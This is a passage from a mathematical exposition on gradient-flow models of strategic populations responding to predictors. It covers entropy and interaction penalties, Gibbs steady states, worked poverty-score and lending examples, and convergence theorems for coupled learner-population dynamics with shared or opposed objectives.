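The penalty is infinite if a positive share of people sits at a single value, because a smooth reference distribution gives that value zero probability. The penalty therefore prevents applicants in the earlier lending example from piling up exactly at the cutoff. Conger and colleagues prove, under their convexity conditions, that the steady state has a continuous density that is positive wherever the reference density is.

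The interaction term attracts people to each other if W grows with distance and repels them if W falls with distance. With W(u) = u²/2, one of the kernels that Conger and colleagues suggest, it pulls each person towards the population mean with a force equal to their distance from it. Because the kernel is symmetric, any two people exert equal and opposite forces on each other. These forces sum to zero over the population, so interaction can't directly move the mean.

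This makes the term a poor description of imitation. If an applicant copies a neighbour who got a loan, the model worsens the neighbour's features by as much as it improves the applicant's. Using an asymmetric W doesn't help, because the asymmetry cancels out of the double integral.

### The steady state as a fixed point

At a steady state, the gradient of δG/δρ is zero wherever there are people. Noise puts some people everywhere, so J + α log(ρ/ρ̃) + W∗ρ must have the same value at every z. Solving for ρ gives

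ρ(z) = ρ̃(z) exp(−[J(z, x) + (W∗ρ)(z)]/α) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the total probability 1. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution, and α plays the role of temperature.

Without interaction, the formula gives the steady state directly. The predictor multiplies the reference density by exp(−J/α), so each increase of α in J makes a location about 2.7 times rarer relative to the reference. With interaction, ρ appears on both sides of the formula, so a steady state is a distribution that the formula returns when we insert it on the right-hand side.

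Such an equation can have several solutions. Monmarché and Reygner (2024), in *Local convergence rates for Wasserstein gradient flows and McKean-Vlasov equations*, study a private cost with two low points. Suppose this cost, including the pull of the reference, is z⁴/4 − z²/2, which is lowest at −1 and 1, and that W(u) = u²/2. The fixed-point equation then requires ρ(z) to be proportional to exp((mz − z⁴/4)/α), where m is the mean of ρ.

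m = 0 is always a solution. For small m, the mean of the density is about 0.676m/√α, which is larger than m if α is below 0.457. Two more solutions then exist, one with a positive mean and one with a negative mean. Monmarché and Reygner report that these two are stable and the symmetric one is unstable. The same people facing the same predictor can therefore gather near −1 or near 1, depending on where they began. The population then depends on its starting point as well as on x, whereas the distribution map D(x) of performative prediction requires it to depend on x alone. If the interaction is repulsive, the same private cost allows only one steady state.

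### A worked example with normal distributions

This worked example takes its numbers from a simulation of Colombian poverty scores by Conger and colleagues, but leaves out the cutoff for government aid so that we can solve it by hand. The reference distribution, which is also the starting population, is normal with mean 54 and variance 10. The entropy weight is α = 0.1, and J = 0.06z, which pulls every household towards lower scores with a constant strength of 0.06.

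The exponent in the Gibbs formula is −(z − 54)²/20 − 0.6z, which equals −(z − 48)²/20 plus a constant. The steady state is therefore normal with mean 48 and variance 10.

To see how the population gets there, average the law of motion over all households. The noise averages to zero, which leaves

dm/dt = −0.06 − 0.01(m − 54),

and therefore m = 48 + 6e^(−0.01t). The rate 0.01 is α divided by the variance of the reference. Half of the shift is complete at t ≈ 69. The variance stays at 10 throughout, because noise adds 0.2 to it per unit of time and the pull towards 54 removes 0.2.

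Halving α to 0.05 doubles the eventual shift to 12 points and halves the rate to 0.005. The mean's initial speed is still 0.06, but the resistance builds up more slowly.

Now add the kernel W(u) = wu²/2, which pulls each household towards the current mean with force w(z − m). These forces average to zero, so the equation for the mean doesn't change. The variance V follows

dV/dt = 0.2 − 2(0.01 + w)V,

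which gives a final variance of 0.1/(0.01 + w) as long as w is above −0.01.

| w | Final mean | Final variance | Rate for the mean | Rate for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (attraction) | 48 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 48 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| −0.005 (repulsion) | 48 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −0.01 (repulsion) | 48 | none | 0.01 | none |

At w = −0.01, the repulsion exactly offsets the pull of the reference, so the variance grows by a constant 0.2 per unit of time and there is no steady state. With stronger repulsion, the variance grows exponentially.

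Interaction does not change the mean, but it can change how many people qualify under a cutoff. If aid goes to households with scores below 47, 1.3% of this population qualifies at the start. At the steady state, 38% qualify without interaction, 33% with w = 0.01 and 41% with w = −0.005.

### Attraction and the guaranteed rate

Attraction makes the variance converge faster, but the whole population can't reach equilibrium faster than its mean does, so a convex W doesn't raise the guaranteed rate.

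*Uniform convergence to equilibrium for granular media* (Bolley, Gentil and Guillin, 2012) gives the general result. Suppose the private cost, including the pull of the reference, has curvature at least λ, and W has curvature at least κ. If κ is negative, any two populations approach each other at a rate of at least λ + κ. If κ is positive, the guaranteed rate is λ + κ only for populations whose means stay equal, and λ in general. The convergence rates that Conger and colleagues prove for populations facing a learner also include no contribution from W.

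For repulsion, this result from Bolley and colleagues improves on the condition of Carrillo and colleagues, which requires the negative curvature of W to be smaller in size than λ/2. With λ = 0.01 and w = −0.005, that condition just fails, but the result of Bolley and colleagues still guarantees a convergence rate of 0.005. The mean and the variance both converge at a rate of 0.01, twice the guaranteed rate. The guaranteed rate falls to zero at w = −0.01, exactly where the steady state disappears, so no weaker condition on the curvatures alone could guarantee convergence.

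### Does the entropy penalty measure effort?

Conger and colleagues justify the entropy penalty as the effort of manipulating features, such as opening or closing credit cards. Strategic classification instead assigns a cost c(z, z′) to each person's move from z to z′, as *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) does. According to *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), researchers usually assume that staying put has zero cost and that a detour never costs less than the direct route. The entropy penalty depends only on how many people are at each z, not on where each person moved from.

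In the worked example without interaction, the entropy penalty and a movement cost for each household happen to give the same shift and the same value. A shift of 6 points gives KL = 36/20 = 1.8, so the entropy penalty is 0.18. If each household instead has a movement cost of (z′ − z)²/200, its best response to a pull of 0.06 is also a shift of 6 points, and the cost is 36/200 = 0.18.

This agreement holds only for shifts of a normal reference. For any other change from a normal reference, the entropy penalty is larger than the least total moving cost. This follows from Talagrand's inequality, which bounds Wasserstein-2 distance by relative entropy. If every household rounded its score to the nearest whole number, nobody would move by more than half a point, but the entropy penalty would be infinite.

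The penalty can be far too small with other references. Suppose the reference has two separate groups of equal size, and 1% of the population leaves one group and blends into the other. The entropy penalty is then about 0.0002α, whether the groups are 10 points apart or 100.

Distance affects how long a change takes, because the flow uses the Wasserstein-2 distance. But the flow applies the cost to each small step separately, and a quadratic cost almost vanishes when we divide a move into small steps. With a cost of (z′ − z)²/200, moving 6 points at once costs 0.18, while six moves of one point cost 0.03 in total. The quadratic cost therefore violates the usual assumption that a detour never costs less than a direct move, and in the continuous limit the total cost of covering any distance is zero. In the example, the entropy penalty is what finally stops the population from moving.

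That penalty pulls people towards the average of the reference, which may be far from where they started. Suppose a household had a score of 44 before the predictor was introduced. The predictor rewards a lower score and pulls it down with force 0.06, but the reference pulls it up with force 0.10, so on average the score rises. If the penalty instead depended on how far the household moved from its own starting score, the score would fall to 38.

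The correlation between a household's initial and current scores also decays as e^(−0.01t), falling to 0.1 by t ≈ 230. Under the individual moving cost, every household would instead keep its rank.

The noise causes this forgetting, however. People who instead steer away from crowded places produce the same distributions, but in the worked example without interaction, all households then have the same velocity, −0.06e^(−0.01t), and each ends exactly 6 points lower than it started. The two models would therefore give an official different answers about which of the households now below a cutoff started above it.

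### Charging individuals for their own moves

*Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria* (Blanchet and Carlier, 2012) presents an older model that keeps track of starting points and still has an energy. Each member of a very large population has a fixed type and chooses an action. We can take the type to be a person's original features z and the action to be the new features z′. The person's total cost is c(z, z′) plus a term that depends on where everyone else goes. This term can include congestion, attraction to others and fixed advantages of some locations.

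If the second cost is the first variation of an energy, an equilibrium results from minimizing that energy plus the least total cost of moving people from the original distribution to the new one. With a quadratic moving cost, this minimization is a single Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto step of finite length from the original population. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance from a reference isn't displacement convex in general, but Blanchet and Carlier found a hidden convexity along paths between two populations that match both to the original one instead of to each other. This convexity gives a unique equilibrium distribution in many cases.

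Replacing the entropy penalty in the worked example with the individual cost (z′ − z)²/200 leaves the final mean at 48 but strengthens the effect of interaction. With w = 0.01, each household ends up half as far from the mean as it began, so the variance is 2.5, compared with 5 under the entropy penalty. With w = −0.005, the distances double and the variance is 40, compared with 20. This happens because the individual cost adds no noise to restore the spread that attraction removes, and no pull towards the centre of the reference to limit the spread that repulsion adds.

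### One weight for noise and reluctance

The weight α determines both how much people's features fluctuate and how strongly people resist change. So in this model, a population whose card use varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the score must also be hard for the lender to influence. The mathematics doesn't require this link. Conger and colleagues use an entropy weight α and a separate potential V in their general model of two interacting populations, and they tie the two together only when they apply the model to strategic populations, by setting V = −α log ρ̃.

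The noise and the pull towards 54 are easy to separate in the worked example. If the noise has weight α and the pull has strength k per point, the final mean is 54 − 0.06/k and the final variance is α/k. With k = 0.01, halving α reduces the variance from 10 to 5 and leaves the mean at 48. If the two were tied, halving α would also halve k, which would leave the variance at 10 and move the mean to 42.

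Setting ρ̃ equal to the initial population also assumes that noise and reluctance were already in balance before the predictor arrived. This can't be right if people were already influencing each other, because that influence would have shaped the initial population. Adding W to a model that uses this population as its reference then counts the influence twice, so the population would start to change even with no predictor.

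Using the initial population as the reference can cause a large error. Suppose w = 0.005, and the population was at rest with mean 54 and variance 10 before the predictor was deployed. Attraction then supplies half the force holding the population together, so the correct reference has variance 20. With this reference, a pull of 0.06 moves the mean to 42 and leaves the variance at 10. With the initial population as the reference, we would instead predict a variance of 6.7 and a mean of 48, which is only half the correct shift.

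The tails of the reference also matter, although data on them are scarce. A two-sided exponential reference with the same mean and variance as the normal one pulls with a constant strength of 0.1/√5, or about 0.045, however far a household has moved. This is weaker than the predictor's pull of 0.06, so the population drifts towards lower scores forever. The convergence theorem of Conger and colleagues excludes this case by requiring the negative logarithm of the reference density to have curvature bounded below by a positive number.

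*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) models noise and cost separately. In its model of noisy response, each person best-responds to the predictor's parameters plus an independent random error. The errors smooth the population's aggregate response, which makes the existence of stable points robust, and the modeller can estimate the size of the errors separately from the cost of moving. If moving from z to z′ costs each household in the worked example (z′ − z)²/200, and households perceive the pull of 0.06 with an error of standard deviation 0.01, the mean falls to 48 and the variance rises from 10 to 11. Larger errors would raise the variance further without making anyone more reluctant to move.

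### Mutual influence as a game

*Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2025) starts from individual utilities. It returns to the parents who buy an attic full of books to impress an admissions office, and points out that books stop being cheap if every parent does this. In its model, k people see a linear classifier and then choose their features simultaneously. Person i's utility rises with their score, falls by a‖z′ᵢ − zᵢ‖² when they move from their original features zᵢ to z′ᵢ, and falls by tᵢⱼ because of each other person j.

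If these costs are symmetric, so that tᵢⱼ = tⱼᵢ, the game has a potential function, which changes by exactly as much as a person's utility whenever that person alone changes features. It is the sum of everyone's gains, minus everyone's moving costs, minus the cost tᵢⱼ for each pair. Each pair counts only once, which is why the gradient-flow energy includes a factor of ½. If the potential function is strictly concave, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, and convex optimization can find it.

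Hossain and colleagues work out two kinds of influence. For a single feature, they model the risk of an audit by

tᵢⱼ = b(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)²(z′ⱼ − zⱼ)²/(k − 1).

Here manipulation becomes more dangerous when others manipulate too, and honest people pay nothing. They model congestion by

tᵢⱼ = b exp(−(z′ᵢ − z′ⱼ)²)/(k − 1).

One example is immigrants who pledge to settle in thinly populated areas to improve their chances of admission. This drives up housing costs there, including for honest people.

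The repulsive interaction kernel W(u) = b exp(−u²) can represent the congestion cost. The audit risk depends on how far each person has moved from their own starting point, which an interaction kernel can't represent. To include the audit risk in a gradient flow, we would have to add each person's original features to their data as fixed features, and replace W(z − z′) with a more general function of two people's data.

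Hossain and colleagues state that there is a unique equilibrium for both kinds of influence if b < a. The gradient flow leads to the same condition for congestion in a very large population. A private cost a(z − z₀)², with the same z₀ for everyone, has curvature 2a, and the kernel has curvature −2b at its most negative. The convergence rate that Bolley and colleagues guarantee is therefore 2(a − b), which is positive exactly when b < a.

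In a small group, congestion requires a stricter condition, b < a(k − 1)/k. Suppose two people start at 0.5 on a feature that doesn't affect the score, and b = 0.9a. Staying put is a Nash equilibrium, but so is moving 0.38 in opposite directions, because each person then avoids enough congestion to outweigh the penalty for moving.

People at a Nash equilibrium still ignore the costs they impose on others, and Blanchet and Carlier design a tax to correct this in their model. If the kernel is symmetric, a person at z imposes a cost of (W∗ρ)(z) on others and bears the same cost from them, so the right tax doubles the interaction force.

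Hossain and colleagues also train classifiers that anticipate the equilibrium. On synthetic data, a classifier trained as if everyone reported truthfully did poorly in nearly all their settings once people responded strategically. Its disadvantage shrank as the penalty for changing features and mutual influence grew, since people then stayed closer to their true features.

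## Retraining while the population moves: shared and opposed objectives

So far the predictor x has stayed fixed while people respond to it. But a lender that retrains every month doesn't wait for its applicants to settle, so x and ρ move at the same time. Conger and colleagues model retraining as gradient descent on the learner's current average loss:

dx/dt = −∇ₓ[∫f(z, x) dρ(z) + V₂(x)].

Here f(z, x) is the loss of predictor x on a person with features z, and V₂ contains the parts of the learner's objective that don't depend on the responding population. In their lending model, V₂ is the average loss on people who never change their features, plus a penalty (κ/2)‖x − x₀‖² for moving away from the initial parameters x₀.

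Meanwhile each person moves according to

dz = [∓∇_z f(z, x) − ∇V₁(z) − ∇(W∗ρ)(z)] dt + √(2α) dB,

where V₁ = −α log ρ̃ supplies the pull of the reference distribution. The minus sign applies when people want the learner's loss on them to be low, so that the two sides share an objective. Users of a recommender system want accurate recommendations, for example, and so does its operator. The plus sign applies when people want the loss to be high, like an ineligible loan applicant who hopes that the lender will misjudge him. The two objectives are then opposed. The equations differ only in this sign, but the conditions for convergence differ a good deal.

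### The learner as a point mass

The population is a distribution and the learner is a vector, which makes it awkward to treat them as one system. Conger and colleagues therefore replace x by a distribution μ over parameters, with all its mass at x. The learner's average loss becomes ∬f dρ dμ + ∫V₂ dμ, and its Wasserstein gradient flow is

∂μ/∂t = div(μ∇ₓ[∫f dρ + V₂]).

This equation moves mass around but has no diffusion term to spread it. Mass that starts at a single point therefore stays together, and its position x(t) follows the original equation for dx/dt. So the change of notation doesn't alter the learner's behaviour. It does give us one distance for the whole system. For two states γ = (ρ, μ) and γ′ = (ρ′, μ′), let

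W̄(γ, γ′)² = W₂(ρ, ρ′)² + W₂(μ, μ′)².

When the learner is a point mass, the last term is just ‖x − x′‖².

In their 2024 work on coupled flows, the same researchers also allow the learner an entropy term and its own interaction kernel. The entropy term spreads μ out, as training with noise would. The results below also hold in that setting, but a learner that simply retrains needs neither term.

Let R(ρ) be the sum of ∫V₁ dρ, the entropy α∫ρ log ρ dz and the interaction energy ½∫(W∗ρ) dρ, and let U(μ) = ∫V₂ dμ. With shared objectives, both sides descend the energy

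F_a(ρ, μ) = ∬f dρ dμ + R(ρ) + U(μ),

and the coupled system is

∂ρ/∂t = div(ρ∇_z δF_a/δρ),  ∂μ/∂t = div(μ∇ₓ δF_a/δμ).

With opposed objectives, the learner descends and the population ascends

F_c(ρ, μ) = ∬f dρ dμ − R(ρ) + U(μ),

which gives

∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρ∇_z δF_c/δρ),  ∂μ/∂t = div(μ∇ₓ δF_c/δμ).

The function that a lender descends includes its applicants' effort R(ρ), which the lender has no interest in. Including R doesn't affect the lender's gradient, because R doesn't depend on μ. Likewise, U doesn't affect the applicants' gradient, because U doesn't depend on ρ.

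### Shared objectives: one energy falls

When the learner and the population share an objective, F_a decreases at the rate I, the mean squared speed of the people plus the squared speed of the learner. This decrease alone doesn't rule out several steady states, or a state that drifts away forever. The 2024 convergence theorem assumes a curvature condition that rules out both.

Let λ_f be a lower bound on the curvature of f in z and x together, meaning on the eigenvalues of its full matrix of second derivatives. It may be negative. Let λ_V1 and λ_V2 be lower bounds on the curvatures of V₁ and V₂. Suppose that W is convex, that f, V₁, V₂ and W are smooth and never negative, and that the initial energy and speed are finite. If

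λ_a = λ_f + min(λ_V1, λ_V2) > 0,

then F_a has a unique minimizer γ∞, which is a steady state, and

F_a(γₜ) − F_a(γ∞) ≤ e^(−2λ_a t) [F_a(γ₀) − F_a(γ∞)].

The distance W̄(γₜ, γ∞) shrinks at the rate λ_a.

Conger and colleagues had proved a narrower version for a learner without noise in 2023. Its rate is λ₁ + min(λ₂ + κ, αλ̃), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the curvatures of the loss on people who respond and people who don't, and λ̃ is the curvature of −log ρ̃. That version requires λ₁ ≥ 0, but the later theorem allows a negative λ_f if the private terms V₁ and V₂ curve enough to make up for it.

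Because the formula takes a minimum, the slower side limits the guaranteed rate. In the poverty-score example, αλ̃ = 0.01. If λ₁ = 0, a learner with κ = 0.04 has a guaranteed rate of 0.01, and raising κ further doesn't improve it.

The proof begins with displacement convexity. Let g(s) be the energy when the people and the parameters have moved a fraction s of the way from state γ₀ to state γ₁ along the shortest Wasserstein-2 paths. Each pair (z, x) moves in a straight line through the joint space of features and parameters, so f contributes at least λ_f W̄² to the second derivative of g. This is why the theorem requires the joint curvature of f. V₁ contributes at least λ_V1 W₂(ρ₀, ρ₁)², and V₂ at least λ_V2 W₂(μ₀, μ₁)². Entropy and convex interaction make nonnegative contributions, so g″ ≥ λ_a W̄².

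A function with this much curvature satisfies g(1) ≥ g(0) + g′(0) + ½λ_a W̄². The slope g′(0) is the average product of the energy's gradient and the displacement, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at least −W̄√I(γ₀). Rearranging gives

F_a(γ₀) − F_a(γ₁) ≤ W̄√I(γ₀) − ½λ_a W̄².

Mathematicians call this an HWI inequality, after the usual letters for the energy, the distance and the rate at which energy dissipates.

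Now let γ₁ be the minimizer. Whatever the value of W̄, the right-hand side is at most I/(2λ_a), so

I(γ) ≥ 2λ_a [F_a(γ) − F_a(γ∞)].

This generalizes the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. It means that the system can't move slowly while its energy is far above the minimum. If we instead let γ₀ be the minimizer, where I = 0, the HWI inequality becomes

W̄(γ, γ∞)² ≤ (2/λ_a) [F_a(γ) − F_a(γ∞)],

which generalizes Talagrand's inequality and turns a small energy gap into a small distance.

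The energy falls at the rate I, so by the first inequality, the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λ_a t). By the second, the distance is then at most √(2G₀/λ_a) e^(−λ_a t), where G₀ is the initial gap.

This argument requires the energy to have a minimizer. The proof that one exists uses a sequence of states whose energies approach the infimum. The curvature of the energy keeps their second moments bounded, so no mass escapes to infinity and a subsequence converges to a minimizer. There can't be two minimizers, because the state halfway between them would have a lower energy.

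### Opposed objectives: distances shrink instead

With opposed objectives, the population raises F_c at a rate equal to its mean squared speed, while the learner lowers it at a rate equal to its own squared speed. F_c can therefore rise or fall, and no common energy replaces it. The flow may not converge, even in very simple cases. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) recall in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* that plain gradient descent in x and ascent in y on the product xy circles the origin forever.

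The work of 2023 proved convergence for opposed objectives only when one side responds instantly, and left open the case of comparable speeds. The theorem of 2024 settles it under separate conditions on the curvature in z and in x. Suppose that −f has curvature at least λ_f1 in z, and f has curvature at least λ_f2 in x. If W is convex and

λ_c = min(λ_f1 + λ_V1, λ_f2 + λ_V2) > 0,

then there is a unique steady state γ∗, and

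W̄(γₜ, γ∗) ≤ e^(−λ_c t) W̄(γ₀, γ∗).

We can prove this by running two copies of the system from different starting states, (ρ, x) and (ρ′, x′). Match the people and share the random shocks within each pair, as with a fixed predictor. Write Δz = z − z′ and Δx = x − x′, and let S be the mean of ‖Δz‖² plus ‖Δx‖². As before, neither the shocks nor a convex W can increase S. The private terms reduce S at a rate of at least 2λ_V1 times the mean of ‖Δz‖² plus 2λ_V2‖Δx‖². The coupling changes S at twice the mean of

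Δz·[∇_z f(z, x) − ∇_z f(z′, x′)] − Δx·[∇ₓf(z, x) − ∇ₓf(z′, x′)].

To evaluate these differences, follow the straight line from (z′, x′) to (z, x). Let f_zz, f_zx and f_xx be the second derivatives of f, averaged along this line. The expression becomes

Δz·f_zzΔz + Δz·f_zxΔx − Δx·f_xzΔz − Δx·f_xxΔx.

The two middle terms are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The first term is at most −λ_f1‖Δz‖² and the last is at most −λ_f2‖Δx‖². Therefore dS/dt ≤ −2λ_c S. At the start S equals the squared distance between the two states, and later it can't be smaller than that distance squared, so

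W̄(γₜ, γ′ₜ) ≤ e^(−λ_c t) W̄(γ₀, γ′₀).

Because of this cancellation, f_zx can be arbitrarily large without weakening the guarantee. With shared objectives, the two middle terms add, and only a bound on the joint curvature can control them.

The argument also works if the learner retrains c times as fast as the equation for dx/dt prescribes. We then divide ‖Δx‖² by c in the definition of S, the middle terms cancel as before, and the guaranteed rate is the smaller of λ_f1 + λ_V1 and c(λ_f2 + λ_V2). *Monotone Multispecies Flows* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that a related condition covers more than two parties.

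The total speed of the system falls, even though no energy does. For small h, the distance between the system's states at times t and t + h is about h times its speed at time t. This distance shrinks at a rate of at least λ_c, so the speed does too. The quantity I, now computed from F_c, therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−2λ_c t).

The theorems for shared and opposed objectives both assume that the equations either have sufficiently smooth solutions or can be approximated by equations that do. Conger and colleagues call the techniques for proving this standard but tedious, and leave a detailed proof to future work.

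### Why the steady state is a Nash equilibrium

At the steady state (ρ∗, x∗), neither the population nor the learner is moving. If we hold the learner at x∗ and let only the population adjust, we have a single population under a fixed predictor. Its objective has positive curvature λ_f1 + λ_V1, so its flow has only one resting state, the best distribution for the population under x∗. Since ρ∗ is at rest, it must be that distribution. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that x∗ is the learner's best response to ρ∗. Neither side can gain by changing alone, whether the change is small or large, so the steady state is a Nash equilibrium.

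The Nash equilibrium is unique. Both gradients vanish at any Nash equilibrium, so a flow that starts there stays there. If there were two equilibria, the distance between them would stay constant, which contradicts the contraction result that the distance between any two solutions shrinks.

Showing that an equilibrium exists is harder, because features and parameters can take any real values. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium when both players choose from compact convex sets and the payoff is convex for one and concave for the other (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024, *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm*). Without such bounds, a best response may not exist. For example, if people gain xz and moving is free, they can always gain more by increasing z when x is positive.

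The curvature of the private terms replaces those bounds by keeping the second moments of ρ and μ bounded for all time, so the flow stays in the space of distributions on which W̄ is finite. On that space, running the flow for any fixed time brings any two states closer together. A fixed-point argument like the one for repeated risk minimization then gives a unique steady state.

Cai and colleagues credit this theorem with answering, for the strongly convex case, the open question of whether such a flow converges to equilibrium in continuous time. They study the version with entropy on both sides and prove that its duality gap shrinks to zero exponentially. The duality gap is the most that the population could gain by switching to its best response, plus the most that the learner could gain by switching to its own, so it is zero exactly at equilibrium.

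### Which losses meet the conditions

In the 2023 lending simulation, the learner adjusts only a threshold x, and its loss on an ineligible applicant is log(1 + e^(3z − x)). This is a convex function of 3z − x, so it is jointly convex in z and x, with λ_f = 0. With shared objectives, the theorem applies if V₁ and V₂ both have positive curvature.

With opposed objectives, the same convexity in z drives applicants apart. The curvature in z reaches 2.25, so the convergence guarantee requires a greater curvature from the pull toward the reference distribution. At α = 0.1, a normal reference would need a standard deviation below 0.21. In simulations, the flow converges without meeting this condition.

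An ordinary logistic regression also learns the weights, so its loss on these applicants is log(1 + e^(x·z)). The product x·z makes this loss nonconvex in x and z jointly. Its lowest joint curvature approaches −1, so with shared objectives V₁ and V₂ must both have a curvature above 1. With opposed objectives, the curvature in z can reach ‖x‖²/4, which increases without limit as the weights grow. No positive λ_c therefore exists unless the weights are bounded, however strong the pull of the reference.

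### A linear example

The following worked example is not from these papers, but it is simple enough to solve by hand. Let z be a single feature, measured from its mean in the reference distribution, and let x be the weight that the predictor gives it. The coupling is f(z, x) = bxz with b > 0. The reference pulls people back with strength a = 0.01 per unit, as in the poverty-score example, and the learner's penalty is ½κ(x − 1)² with κ = 0.04. The weight 1 is therefore the learner's choice if nobody responds. Let m be the population's mean. With shared objectives,

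dm/dt = −am − bx,  dx/dt = −κ(x − 1) − bm.

With opposed objectives, only the sign of bx changes:

dm/dt = −am + bx,  dx/dt = −κ(x − 1) − bm.

The coupling is linear in z, so a population that starts at its normal reference distribution shifts without changing shape, and the two means describe the whole system.

With shared objectives, raising x by one unit lowers the population's preferred mean by b/a, which raises the learner's preferred x by b²/(aκ). The responses reinforce each other, but if b² < aκ (here, b < 0.02), they shrink to zero and x settles at 1/(1 − b²/(aκ)). With opposed objectives, the responses counteract each other, and x settles at 1/(1 + b²/(aκ)) for every b.

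| b | λ_a | Rate, shared | Final x, shared | Rate, opposed | Final x, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0092 | 1.07 | 0.0109 | 0.94 |
| 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.0038 | 2.29 | 0.025 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | none | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.0085 | none | 0.025 | 0.31 |

The lowest joint curvature of bxz is −b, so λ_a = 0.01 − b. At b = 0.015 this is negative, yet the shared system converges at rate 0.0038. The formula for λ_a is too pessimistic because it adds the lowest curvatures of the coupling and the private terms, which occur in different directions. The coupling curves down most when z and x change by equal and opposite amounts, and the private terms curve up least when z changes alone.

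A bilinear coupling also violates the theorem's condition that f is never negative. Moving the private terms into the coupling fixes both problems. Let the new f be bxz + ½az² + ½κ(x − 1)² plus a constant, and set V₁ and V₂ to zero. This changes the energy only by that constant. For b below 0.02, the new f has positive joint curvature, and a large enough constant makes it nonnegative. The theorem then applies, with λ_a equal to the actual rate in the table.

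At b = 0.03 with shared objectives, there is still a resting point at x = −0.8 and m = 2.4, but the means diverge, and their distance from it eventually doubles about every 81 units of time. The resting point is a Nash equilibrium, because each side is at its best response to the other. But a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from moving alone, so it need not be stable. Here the two sides can lower the common energy without limit by moving together.

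Opposed objectives have λ_c = 0.01 for every b, because bxz is linear in each variable and only the private terms contribute. The actual rate is higher. For b above 0.015 it is 0.025, the average of a and κ. The strong coupling keeps passing deviations between the population, which has a weak restoring force, and the learner, which has a strong one. (At exactly b = 0.015, the decay has an extra factor that grows linearly in time.)

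For b above 0.015, the opposed system spirals towards its equilibrium. When b = 0.03 and the system starts from m = 0 and x = 1, people inflate the feature and the learner responds by lowering its weight. The mean overshoots to 1.015 at t ≈ 81 and the weight falls to 0.274 at t ≈ 121, before they settle at 0.923 and 0.308. One full turn of the spiral takes 242 units of time and shrinks deviations by a factor of more than 400, so hardly any oscillation remains after the first overshoot. At b = 0.3, a turn takes 21 units and leaves 59% of the deviation, so the learner's weight would oscillate many times.

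With b = 0.03, the learner's own objective, bxm + ½κ(x − 1)², rises from 0 at the start to 0.018 at equilibrium, even though the learner moves downhill throughout, but the duality gap goes to zero. The gap starts at 0.045, which is what the population would gain by moving its mean immediately to 3, its best response to x = 1. The learner has nothing to gain at the start because x = 1 is optimal when m = 0.

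### The equilibrium and performative prediction

At equilibrium, x is optimal for the population D(x) that settles under it, so it is performatively stable, but in general it isn't a performative optimum. In the linear example with opposed objectives and b = 0.03, the population settles at a mean of 3x. A learner that anticipated this would minimize 0.09x² + 0.02(x − 1)², choosing x ≈ 0.18 instead of 0.31 and reducing its loss from 0.0181 to 0.0164.

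This is consistent with the theory of zero-sum games, in which a player gains nothing by committing first when a Nash equilibrium like this one exists. The opposed system became a zero-sum game only through the term −R(ρ), which counts people's effort as a gain for the learner, and a real lender gains nothing when applicants go to more trouble. With that term included, committing to a weight first would bring no advantage, and the best commitment would be 0.31. Adding the term leaves the learner's gradient unchanged while the learner treats the population as given, but changes it once the learner anticipates the population's response.

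### An opposed flow that never settles

Entropy spreads distributions out, which might seem enough to stop an opposed system from circling even when λ_c is negative. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien showed that it isn't. In their example, the learner and the population both have an entropy term with a small weight, and the payoff is

f(z, x) = kxz − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + z²/2 − z⁴/12.

The learner lowers this payoff and the population raises it. Near zero, the quadratic terms push both sides outwards, so λ_c = −1. Further out, the quartic terms push them back.

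Without noise, and with everyone starting at the same z, the system is

dx/dt = −kz + x − x³/3,  dz/dt = kx + z − z³/3.

Let r be the distance of (x, z) from the origin. The coupling only rotates the point, so it drops out of the equation for r², which changes at the rate 2r² − (2/3)(x⁴ + z⁴). Since x⁴ + z⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the distance grows when r² is below 3 and shrinks when r² is above 6. Every path that doesn't start at the origin therefore approaches a cycle on which r² stays between 3 and 6. For large k, the cycle is nearly a circle of radius 2, and one turn takes about 2π/k.

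With noise, people scatter around their mean m. A small deviation from the mean grows at the rate 1 − m², so it grows when |m| < 1 and shrinks when |m| > 1. The average of m² over the cycle is at least 3/2, so deviations shrink overall, provided each turn is fast enough that they don't build up while |m| < 1. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien proved that for large k and a small entropy weight, distributions that start concentrated near the cycle stay near it forever.

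The game still has exactly one Nash equilibrium once we include the entropy terms, and the flow can't converge to anything else. Whether it converges therefore depends on where the two sides start. In *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system*, Seo, Shin and Monmarché (2026) proved that flows of this kind converge exponentially if they start close enough to the equilibrium, even if the payoffs aren't convex or concave.

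## When the population or the learner responds much faster

An advertising company can refit its model every night, while its users change their search habits over months. A government may keep an eligibility rule for years, while applicants learn to meet it within weeks. The convergence theorem for opposed objectives covers both cases, but it describes the motion of both the learner and the population. If one side is so fast that it is always at its best response, we only need to follow the slower side, and we can compare where it ends up with the stable points and optima of performative prediction.

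Conger and colleagues proved convergence in both limits in 2023, and in 2024 they removed an awkward assumption from one of the proofs. In both papers the learner wants a low loss and the responding population wants a high one. Let

G(ρ, x) = ∫f(z, x) dρ + V₂(x) − R(ρ)

be the energy F_c with the learner at a single point x. R(ρ) is what people's behaviour costs them, the entropy penalty plus the interaction energy, and V₂ includes the penalty (κ/2)‖x − x₀‖².

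### The two limits

Suppose first that the learner is fast. Let b(ρ) be the predictor that minimizes G(ρ, x) for the current population. People then move according to

∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρ∇[f(z, b(ρ)) − α log(ρ/ρ̃) − W∗ρ]).

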